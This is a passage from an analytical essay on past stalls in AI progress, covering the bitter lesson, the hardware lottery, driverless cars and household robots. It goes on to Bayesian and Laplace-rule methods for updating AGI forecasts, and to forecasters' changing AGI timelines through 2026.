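Only two explanations are rated "supported" without qualification, and both ratings can be disputed. Chess programs kept improving throughout and were late only against the ten-year forecast that Simon and Newell made in 1958. The experiments with slowed-down programs also suggest that faster machines were enough to reach the goal but not necessary. Backpropagation did end the first stall in neural networks, but such networks took another 26 years to recognise ordinary photographs well. A reader who judges progress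 by photo recognition rather than by the training of hidden layers could treat the whole period to 2012 as one stall and lower the verdict to "partly supported".

General problem solving is harder to judge. A defender can say that McCarthy was right about representation, since language models hold facts in a form they can use, although researchers never worked out that form. Like Lenat with common sense and the Go programmers with pattern recognition, he judged well what programs could not do but predicted poorly how they would come to do it.

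The explanation that text was running out is still undecided. Pretraining improved faster in 2026, after developers had changed their methods, but outsiders don't know how much of the improvement came from new text and how much from better use of old text.

In several rows, the idea that ended the stall was already in print during the stall, but researchers could not yet get good results with it. Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, Brügmann tried random games in Go in 1993, and reinforcement learning was decades old when OpenAI used it to train o1.

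### Ingredients that work only together

Suppose a program's score is the smaller of two numbers, one for the quality of its method and one for its computing power. Both start at 2.

| | Method | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With more compute | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| With a better method | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| With both | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose a system's score stays at 2 if a group either quadruples its computing power or improves its method, but rises to 8 if it does both. A group that tries only the first will wrongly conclude that computing power was not the obstacle, and one that tries only the second will wrongly conclude that the idea was worthless. If a group makes one change and later adds the other, the later change gets all the credit for the six-point gain. The gain can't be attributed to just one of them, though averaging over the two possible orders gives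 each three points.

This example shows a weakness in the test used for every case so far. The last ingredient to arrive always passes, because supplying it ended the stall and supplying the others had not. It helps to ask also whether the ingredient would have worked if it had come first. Backpropagation does fairly well on this second test, since the computers of the 1970s could have trained LeCun's digit reader, though slowly. AlexNet does badly, since a 500-MIPS computer of 1998 would have needed about 90 years to train it.

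A method's advantage usually grows with scale rather than appearing in full at some threshold. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates that the early transformer's advantage was about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest networks in the paper's experiments had only 29 million weights.

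If this is roughly right, the transformer, a single idea from 2017, kept adding to efficiency every year. Developers of notable models were increasing their computing power about fourfold a year, and each increase widened the transformer's lead over the architectures it had replaced. Someone measuring efficiency year by year would have seen what looked like a steady supply of new ideas.

The earlier cases include examples of both failures. A fast computer did little for GnuGo without Monte Carlo tree search, and reinforcement learning could do little for language models until larger pretraining runs had made them good enough. Chess is an exception, because a better program and a faster machine can largely substitute for each other, at least up to the level of a human champion.

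### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a general theory of how AI progresses. He describes a cycle that he thinks has repeated for seventy years. Researchers build what they know about a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but then results level off. The breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses less knowledge of the subject and improves as computers get faster. He names two such methods, search and learning, and takes his evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

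The cycle also fits machine translation, where IBM's system used word counts to outperform systems based on decades of work on grammar. It fits expert systems best, although he doesn't mention them. Each new rule made those programs slightly better but harder to maintain, and machines eventually gained broad knowledge by learning it from text.

Sutton's lesson is less useful as advice. The General Problem Solver was a general method based on search, so someone who followed his advice in 1960 might well have backed it, and faster computers would hardly have helped. Sutton complains that researchers worked as if their computing power would stay constant, but according to Moravec's figures, most of them were right to do so until 1990. For most of that time, nobody had a working way to train hidden layers, so learning was not yet a method that more computation could improve.

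Sutton partly concedes this when he writes that progress came once there was massive computation "and a means was found to put it to good use". He also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure in the form of convolution. AlexNet would have needed far more examples without it. So he is right about what most of the successful methods had in common, but many failed ones had it too, and his essay offers no way to tell beforehand which methods will succeed.

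### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020), a computer scientist then at Google, drew a different lesson from much of the same history. In *The Hardware Lottery* she argues that an idea can win because it suits the available machines and software, even if a rival is better. She borrows Tolstoy's opening line from *Anna Karenina*, that happy families are all alike and each unhappy one is unhappy in its own way. An idea needs everything to be right at once to succeed, and a shortage of any one thing can make it fail, as in the two-number example but with more numbers.

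Hooker's main case is the second stall in neural networks. Ordinary processors do a few calculations at a time, but neural networks need many at once. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker recounts, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors. Software also mattered, because the programming languages AI researchers preferred, LISP and Prolog, made it easy to manipulate symbols but did nothing to help with neural networks.

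She worries that the same thing is happening now. Capsule networks, a design from Hinton's group, rely on operations that run slowly on chips made for standard networks, so researchers can't easily find out how well they would work at large scale. As chips become more specialised, trying unusual designs gets more expensive.

Sutton would say the losing ideas deserved to lose. Hooker argues that nobody can be sure of that until the ideas have been run on hardware that suits them. Japan's Fifth Generation project came close to doing this for symbolic AI and achieved little. One project is not a fair trial of every symbolic method, but this one makes bad luck with hardware an unconvincing explanation of why expert systems failed.

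*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) disputes another implication of the word "lottery", that researchers have no control over hardware. It argues that they can influence what manufacturers build, and recommends that they write algorithms for coming machines before those machines are widely available. Hsu went further in chess, designing Deep Blue's chips around the search he wanted to run.

### Three kinds of impossibility

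Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems about perceptrons with one trained layer still hold. The harm came from readers who applied them to networks with more layers. A theorem about a narrow method is the safest kind of impossibility claim, but it rules out very little because people can change the method.

Judgments about whole approaches have a mixed record. Dreyfus was right about the limits of programs that follow hand-written rules, and Fotland was right that brute-force search would not master Go. Minsky and Papert were wrong to call networks with several layers sterile, and Elaine Rich's textbook was wrong to dismiss learning from a random start. The correct judgments came with a reason why more of the same would not help. The exceptions to a rule, or the positions in a search, multiply faster than anyone can deal with them. The wrong judgments were mostly based on the fact that nobody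 had succeeded yet. Fortner, however, gave a reason and was still wrong. He argued that statistical speech recognition was limited because speech itself carries too little information, and deep networks disproved this with the same recordings.

The explanations that judged the goal itself unattainable were the least accurate. Bar-Hillel was wrong about translation, Pierce about the phonetic typewriter, and Dreyfus about digital computers. Only Winograd and Flores's argument about commitment survives, because nothing a machine does could test it.

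### Stalls that have not ended

The choice of cases partly explains that last result. The claim that a goal is impossible can be refuted only if the stall ends, and nearly all the stalls in the table have ended. Suppose that pessimists call 20 stalled goals impossible, that ten of them are, and that after fifty years people have reached seven of the other ten. A historian who studies only those seven will find that the pessimists were wrong every time, even though they were right about half of the 20 goals and about ten of the 13 still unreached.

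The same selection makes the compute explanation look stronger. Computers became faster and cheaper for decades, whatever AI researchers did, so goals that mainly needed calculation were likely to be reached and to get into a table like this one. Goals that need an idea nobody has had yet are still unmet, so they are left out. Omitting unmet goals also makes stalls look shorter, because the longest ones are the most likely to be still going on.

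A fairer check is to follow up on all the forecasts people made, whether or not they came true. In the 2010s, people made confident forecasts about both driverless cars and household robots, and only driverless cars have come close to meeting them.

### Driverless cars

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites several forecasts about self-driving cars. In 2015 the *Guardian* predicted that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and Business Insider's research service expected ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2017, according to Smart Cities Dive, Ford expected to sell "Level 4" technology by 2021, meaning cars that need no help from a driver within set areas and conditions.

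In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber gave up its self-driving project in 2020, and Lyft gave up its own in 2021. In October 2022 *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) used "winter", the old word for a collapse in AI's fortunes. The following week Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint venture, and Fortune (2022) quoted Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, as saying that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were "a long way off". A year later a car from Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. General Motors suspended the service and later shut it down.

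People explained the delay in several ways:

- A Ford executive quoted in The Robot Report said that wide use would need "significant breakthroughs" in low-cost sensors, in algorithms that run on limited computers, and in neural networks.
- Mitchell blamed a lack of common sense, as McCarthy had with expert systems.
- *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the difficulty in reliability. Getting AI to do something is much easier than getting AI to do it every time. It estimates that companies and investors had spent about $100 billion in a decade, which makes lack of money a poor explanation.
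- Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Google's self-driving division, called the promise "an illusion", as Landymore, in *Godfather of Self-Driving Cars Says the Tech Is Going Nowhere*, reports.

When they said these things, the same division, by then a company called Waymo, was already selling driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it operates in 15 American cities.

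So the goal was realistic. Reliability has held up best as an explanation, because the remaining failures occur in unusual situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but so many of them sent requests for human confirmation that they blocked junctions while they waited. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed work zone on a freeway. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that similar incidents had led Waymo to suspend freeway rides six months earlier, and that this time the state barred its driverless cars from California's freeways and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. The company still provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on ordinary streets.

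It is much harder to say whether the delay was caused by a missing principle or by a lack of compute or data. Waymo improved its sensors, software and driving data together, so its progress doesn't show which explanation is right. Waymo also reached an easier goal than the one forecast. Most people in 2017 expected to own a car that could take them anywhere, whereas a taxi can stay within a mapped area, spread the cost of its sensors over many passengers and call for help. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, or about once every 200 miles.

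The sceptics were right about dates. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and the posts published with it, Brooks lists twenty forecasts that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. Farley has not yet been proved wrong about profit. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results separately.

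On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major city before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he declines to count the forecast as a miss, because people still help the cars remotely. He is right about the remote help, but a passenger would probably still say that he was too pessimistic. He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, which looks safe.

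### How long ideas take

Brooks thinks the executives confused processes that move at different speeds. He estimates that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Going from a well-engineered product to mass use typically takes another twenty years or more for software, and longer for manufactured goods. Changing the whole economy takes over fifty years of continuous large-scale use. Excitement can spread in months, so people hear about a demonstration and expect the rest to follow at the same pace.

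Driverless cars fit Brooks's figures well. In 1987 he saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Twenty years later, a Pentagon contest on imitation city streets persuaded people that such cars might be practical, and paid driverless rides came 13 years after that. Neural networks also fit, since about fifty years passed between the first trained units and AlexNet. Language models don't fit, because people all over the world were using chatbots built on the transformer within six years of its appearance in 2017. The computers and internet connections were already in place, so nothing had to be manufactured and installed. Brooks's figures are rules of thumb from a long career, and they probably apply best to machines that have to move among people.

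### Household robots

A household robot would have to do this in every home, each with different furniture, stairs and clutter. In 2018 Brooks predicted that robots able to get around almost any American home would not appear in laboratory demonstrations before 2026, as expensive products before 2030, or as affordable products before 2035. By the summer of 2026 he had seen no such demonstration, nor any robot that could reliably help an old person out of bed or carry a parcel from a van into a house. He now thinks he was too optimistic about the later dates.

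The makers of humanoid robots disagree, and one chief executive has forecast that the robots will be in a tenth of American households by 2030. The makers in effect blame a lack of data. They argue that if a network can learn language from enough text, it should be able to learn to control a robot's hands from enough recordings of people using theirs. Brooks answers that they are recording the wrong thing, because videos leave out touch, and that robot hands will remain far inferior to human ones beyond 2036. He also thinks that walking robots are unsafe near people without new kinds of machinery, because a heavy robot can fall on someone. He is less sure that learning is the wrong approach altogether.

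His views deserve some weight because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. But he now sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids. Some evidence also goes against his views. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data, though they did not always succeed.

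No explanation of this delay has yet been proved or ruled out, including the claim that the goal is impossible. Sutton's lesson favours the companies, because they are betting on learning and scale. It would look much weaker if they spent ten years collecting recordings and their robots still could not clear a table. The delay resembles the one in driverless cars in 2022, with missed dates, large investments and talk of missing breakthroughs. But Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in 2022 with no driver in the car, whereas Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes all relied on a person operating the robot remotely.

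## How a forecaster should update when nothing happens

Nobody can yet say why household robots are late, but companies and investors still have to guess when they will arrive. Each year without them is evidence, and how much a forecaster should update depends on what they expected to happen that year.

To apply Bayes' rule, a forecaster lists the possible explanations for a stall, gives each a probability, and multiplies that probability by the chance that the stall would have continued if the explanation were true. The forecaster then divides each product by the total of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent. An explanation becomes less probable only if it made a continued stall less likely than its rivals did on average, weighted by their probabilities.

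Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster starts with the probabilities in the first column below. If a principle is missing, researchers have a 3 per cent chance of finding it each year. Ten years pass without progress, and nobody gets more compute or data in that time.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of ten stalled years | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible goal | 10% | 1 | 0.100 | 11% |
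| Missing principle | 40% | 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737 | 0.295 | 33% |
| Too little compute | 30% | 1 | 0.300 | 34% |
| Too little data | 20% | 1 | 0.200 | 22% |

The forecaster has learned very little. The probability that the goal is impossible has risen by one percentage point, and the probability of the compute explanation has risen by four because nobody tested it. If Moravec was right that AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, that explanation went untested for most of those thirty years.

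The result changes if compute grew a thousandfold during the ten years. Suppose that a stall caused by a shortage of compute would then have had only a 10 per cent chance of continuing. The next table shows the result, along with results for two longer stalls. The last column assumes that both compute and data increased greatly, and that the stall had a 10 per cent chance of continuing whichever shortage had caused it.

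| Explanation | Before | Ten years, compute up a thousandfold | Fifty years, nothing added | Fifty years, compute and data both tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible goal | 10% | 16% | 15% | 42% |
| Missing principle | 40% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Too little compute | 30% | 5% | 44% | 13% |
| Too little data | 20% | 32% | 29% | 8% |

The length of a stall is a poor guide to how much it proves. In this example, a fifty-year stall in which people tried only new ideas is slightly weaker evidence that the goal is impossible than a ten-year stall in which compute grew a thousandfold. The probability that the goal is impossible rises much only when people have tried every remedy they can think of, and even then it stays below half.

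The calculation assumes that exactly one thing is missing, which was often untrue in the past. Suppose half of the 30 per cent assigned to compute should go to the view that the goal needs both more compute and a new idea, which researchers again have a 3 per cent chance of finding each year. A thousandfold rise in compute then lowers the chance that compute is at least part of the answer to 17 per cent instead of 5. A forecaster who leaves out joint causes will dismiss compute as an explanation too soon.

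### Eight drawers

People searching for something often feel both that it probably isn't there and that it must be in the next place they look. Both feelings can be correct. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80 per cent chance that an assistant put a letter in the desk, and if so it is equally likely to be in any drawer. The owner opens the drawers one by one.

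*Diminishing Hopes*, on the website Cut the Knot, simplifies the calculation by adding two imaginary locked drawers to represent the 20 per cent chance that the letter is somewhere else. All ten drawers are then equally likely to hold the letter. After four turn out to be empty, six remain, four of which can be opened. The probability that the letter is in the desk is now 4/6, and the probability that it is in the next drawer is 1/6.

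| Empty drawers so far | Letter is somewhere in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

In general, if a desk has *n* drawers and the starting probability that it contains the object is *L*, then after *i* empty drawers the probability that the object is in the desk is (*n* − *i*)*L* / (*n* − *iL*), and the probability that it is in the next drawer is *L* / (*n* − *iL*). Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. The first falls and the second rises until they are equal at the last drawer.

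The same reasoning applies to levels of compute as to drawers. A forecaster might be 80 per cent sure that one of the next eight tenfold increases in compute will be enough for some goal, and consider each equally likely to be the one. In 1990 the estimates of the brain's computing power suggested a search of about this size, since they were six to ten tenfold increases above 1 MIPS. If the first four increases are not enough, the forecaster should be less confident that compute will ever be enough, but more confident that the next increase will be.

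To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs to know how fast compute is growing. If it doubles every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes five years, so a 17 per cent chance that the next tenfold increase is enough comes to about 3 per cent a year. If it grows fourfold a year, as it has in recent training runs, a tenfold increase takes 20 months and the chance is about 10 per cent a year. If compute doesn't grow, the chance is zero however many years pass.

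Starting out certain is dangerous for a forecaster. Falk and colleagues recall a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective concludes that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. As each bust is smashed and found empty, he grows more confident about the next, until he is certain of the sixth. Somebody who had begun with a 50 per cent chance that Holmes was right would, after five empty busts, have given the sixth only one chance in seven. Similarly, a person who is certain that scale will be enough can only take a failed increase as a reason to expect more from the next one.

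The rising short-term chance also explains why people keep searching. If a 10 per cent chance justified opening the first drawer, an 11 per cent chance justifies opening the second. Benkert and Letina (2024) reach a similar result in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, using an economic model where a researcher chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. In the model, a search worth starting is worth continuing until a project succeeds, which may never happen. A company's decision to keep investing in a stalled goal is therefore weak evidence that the goal can be reached.

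All this depends on having a known number of equally likely drawers. If the early drawers were the most likely, each empty drawer would lower both kinds of hope. Suppose the row of drawers is endless and the first has a 40 per cent chance, the second 20, the third 10, and so on, halving each time. These chances also add up to 80 per cent. But as the first three drawers turn out empty, the chance for the next one falls from 40 per cent to 33, then 25, then 17.

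### Laplace's rule

Often nobody knows how many drawers there are. Forecasters then try to estimate the hazard rate, the chance that a breakthrough comes in the next unit of time or effort (called a trial), given that it has not come yet. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century, using the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow as his example.

Assume that every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that beforehand every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* trials will all fail, given that the first *n* did:

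(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

In the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, no one has built a machine that can do everything a person's mind can do. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of ten more failures under Laplace's rule of succession is 71/81, so the chance of success by 2036 is about 12 per cent.

A year is an odd unit because far more people work on AI in a year now than in 1956. If a trial is instead one researcher's work for a year, and research began at one researcher-year per year and grew continuously at 10 per cent a year, then the first seventy years contain about 11,000 trials and the next ten about 19,000. The rule then gives a 63 per cent chance of success in those ten years. A third option is to count each 1 per cent increase in the total research done so far as a trial.

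| Trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A researcher-year | 10,956 | 18,843 | 63% |
| A 1% rise in total research, counted from the end of the first year | 930 | 101 | 10% |

The same history and the same rule give answers that differ by a factor of six, depending on the unit a forecaster counts, and the rule doesn't determine which unit to use. Past performance helps a little. In 1976, 1986, 1996, 2006 and 2016, a forecaster who counted researcher-years would have put the chance of success within ten years at 63 per cent or more. In 1976, that forecaster would have put the chance of failure throughout the next fifty years at about 0.6 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one who counted calendar years and about 44 per cent for one who counted percentage increases. So the history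 of AI is strong evidence against counting researcher-years, which gives the most exciting answer, at least when the forecaster also uses Laplace's starting assumption.

### Davidson's lower starting point

The rule's other weakness is its assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely, which gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2021, Davidson pointed out that with yearly trials the rule would have given a 91 per cent chance of AGI within ten years of Dartmouth. The chance would have been 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with monthly ones.

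Davidson lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1 in *N*, his preferred version works like Laplace's rule with *N* − 2 extra failures already counted, so after *n* real failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*). The forecaster also chooses when to start counting, what unit to use for a trial, and how fast failures lower the estimate. Within the limits Davidson considers reasonable, the first-trial chance matters more than the start date or the speed of updating.

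He based that chance on how often comparable efforts succeed. The groups he considered included ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value.

The next table extends his method to 2026. The last column adds to each row a 10 per cent probability, as of 1956, that AGI was impossible, and updates it on the seventy failures.

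| Chance in the first year | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Next ten years, if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% | 89% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% | 11% |

Someone who expected quick success in 1956 should now be nearly 90 per cent sure that AGI will never come. Allowing for that, they should see a 1.4 per cent chance of success in the next ten years, less than the 2.3 per cent for someone who started at 1 in 300. Failure is more informative for people who had higher expectations. Those who always thought AGI would take centuries have hardly any reason to change their minds after seventy years without it. Davidson wrote that the failure so far is "not strong evidence" for a low chance of AGI by 2036.

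His own estimates used information up to the end of 2020. For AGI by 2036 he got 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted percentage increases in research, and 15 per cent when he counted increases in the compute used for the largest systems. The last two are higher because he expected research and compute to grow unusually fast. After combining the three and assigning a 10 per cent chance to AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

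A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, called the framework "useless" because nobody can say what the first trial was. Davidson had partly answered this objection. He would choose the chance of success over a longer period, such as the first twenty years, and then divide that period into trials of any convenient length. He acknowledges that this choice still rests on judgement. In the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he also agreed that the optimism of AI's founders was some reason for a higher starting chance. But in his list of the best examples of fast and dramatic technical progress, the average wait was still more than fifty years, and the list left out the many projects that failed.

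Others may object that the chance of success can't be constant, since AGI might require several steps in a fixed order. The models of this kind that Davidson tried gave a much lower chance in the first decades, but then agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two, because they contained no information about how many steps remained.

The most serious limitation of Davidson's method is that he deliberately left out all evidence about how close the programs have come and how fast they are improving. In 2020 that probably made his near-term figures too high, as he acknowledged. In 2026 it makes them too low, because a forecaster who stopped at 2.6 per cent would be ignoring programs that write most of their developers' code. His method gives a starting point to people who know only that a goal has not been reached, but most people who follow a stall know more than that.

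### Do long stalls predict long stalls?

Under Laplace's rule, the longer a forecaster has waited without success, the longer they should expect to keep waiting. After *n* failures, there is an even chance that the wait will last at least another *n* + 1 trials. If each year counts as one trial, a goal that has stalled for seventy years has about an even chance of taking at least seventy more. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson notes that two earlier forecasters, Fallenstein and Mennen, used Laplace's rule to argue for a Pareto distribution, in which the expected further wait grows in proportion to the wait so far. A commenter on the forum version of the report compared the rule to an argument by the physicist J. Richard Gott. Gott argued that someone who observes a process at a random moment is as likely to be in its second half as in its first, and so should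 expect it to continue for about as long as it already has.

A long stall should change a forecast because the forecaster is uncertain how hard the goal is. If the forecaster knew that the chance was 3 per cent a year, a stall would change nothing, and the chance for the next ten years would always be 26 per cent. Suppose instead that the yearly chance is equally likely to be 10 per cent, if the goal is easy, or 1 per cent, if it is hard. The average is 5.5 per cent. Twenty years without success are nearly seven times as likely if the goal is hard, so the probability that it is easy drops from 50 to 13 per cent, and the average yearly chance drops to about 2.2 per cent. The average falls because the forecaster has learned that the goal was probably hard all along, not because it became harder.

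This reasoning holds as long as people keep making the same kind of attempt at about the same rate. There is a recent example from mathematics of what can happen when that changes. In November 2026, Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI's AI had solved the two big open problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under given constraints.

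One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It concerns how many edges an ant might need to walk along to get from one corner of a flat-sided solid to another, in any number of dimensions. The original Hirsch conjecture gave a simple limit on that number, but in 2010 Francisco Santos refuted it with a solid that exceeded the limit by 5 per cent. Mathematicians then asked whether the number could still be limited by some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. Specialists disagreed, and Huiberts writes that most "would not wager on either option". The AI proved that the number can grow faster than any such power.

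The other problem concerned linear programming, which businesses use for tasks such as scheduling and transport. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work in 1979, mathematicians had known a method whose number of steps stays manageable but depends on how many digits the input numbers have. OpenAI's AI found a method whose number of steps also stays manageable but doesn't depend on the number of digits.

A third case is more striking because organised efforts had already failed. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running two Polymath projects, online collaborations in which many mathematicians work on one problem together. The first, in 2010, tried to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The second, in 2015 and 2016, worked on the sunflower conjecture, a question about overlapping sets that Paul Erdős and Richard Rado posed in 1960. OpenAI released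 solutions to both on 24 November 2026.

By Laplace's rule with calendar years, the sunflower conjecture had a 1.5 per cent chance of being resolved in 2026. But the number of attempts per year was no longer steady. Suppose, again with invented figures, that mathematicians had put 1,320 person-years of serious work into a problem since 1960 and that AI then added the equivalent of 5,000 in a few months. Applied to person-years, the rule gives a 79 per cent chance of a solution in those months. The error in the low figure came from counting years instead of work, not from Laplace's rule.

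These examples are a limited guide to other stalls. They suffer from the same selection bias as the historical cases, because solved problems attract more notice than the old problems AI has attempted and left open. They also required only reasoning, and a computer could check the results. A thousandfold increase in machine reasoning would do less for a goal that depends on better motors or on permission to drive on a freeway. Still, the examples show that the age of a stall, which helps predict how long it will last while the inputs stay the same, can lose most of its predictive value within a few months when they change.

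### How forecasters changed their minds

According to Muehlhauser, the statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, would come in 1978. In 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24, and Laplace's rule would also have lengthened it.

In the earliest survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult person. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. In 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, no program could yet match an adult across the full range of mental tasks, so the first two groups were wrong and the largest was right. The survey did not measure how confident the respondents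 were, so we can't tell firm beliefs from guesses.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 experts seldom discussed human-level AI as something that might come within a few decades. He thinks one reason was that they had learned from the failure of the early forecasts. He knows of no other survey on the question until 2005. Human-level AI did not arrive in the twentieth century, so their silence held up as a forecast, but it is harder to defend as an update. A few years of work with hand-written programs on very slow machines had failed, which is strong evidence only against the views of people who had expected those programs to succeed. The field's founders had expected this, so they had the most reason to revise their views. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that the field was "being whipsawed by our history" and feared another round of exaggeration and disappointment.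 Researchers who have been embarrassed once may avoid giving dates at all, which leaves them with no forecast to correct.

Forecasts since 2020 are much better documented. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving itself during 2027. Their later post for the AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists the year by which each of them thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures for April 2026 follow from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both dates forward by about a year and a half.

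| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The claim that pretraining had stopped working had a small effect on these forecasts. When Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he mainly cited an argument about benchmarks, but added that events like "the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions. The dates moved back further in 2025 because progress, though real, was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. With more data, they later raised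 this to about 75 per cent.

In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, citing faster growth in the length of software tasks that models could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August Kokotajlo thought it as likely as not that AI would fully automate coding by November 2027. Lifland gave the same odds for January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would take until October 2070 or longer.

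The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by then was under 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

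A surprise of that size should reduce trust in the model as well as change its output. A forecaster who was 90 per cent confident in a model that gave the event a 4 per cent chance, and 10 per cent confident in a rival that gave it 40 per cent, should become 47 per cent confident in the first model after the event happens. The measurement may also be wrong. METR said that it would not be surprised if the true speed-up in progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a result at the lower end would have been much less surprising.

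Many other forecasters revised their timelines in the same direction at the same time. Wiblin (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, described how expected timelines became much shorter in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of the year until they were longer than before those models. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post that tracks individual forecasters, found that only one of them moved their date earlier during 2025, while everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 did so. It notes that a consistent Bayesian should not be able to predict the direction of their next change. A forecaster who gives an event 50 per cent today but is sure to say 40 per cent next month should already say 40 per cent.

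That principle applies to probabilities, not to median dates. If the chance of success is known to be 3 per cent a year, the median wait is always about 23 years, so the median date moves one year later each year. It moves because an early success, which would have pulled the average the other way, did not happen, not because the forecaster has become more pessimistic about the goal. An uneventful year should therefore make the date slightly later, whereas swings of several years in each direction suggest that people are reacting strongly to the latest models.

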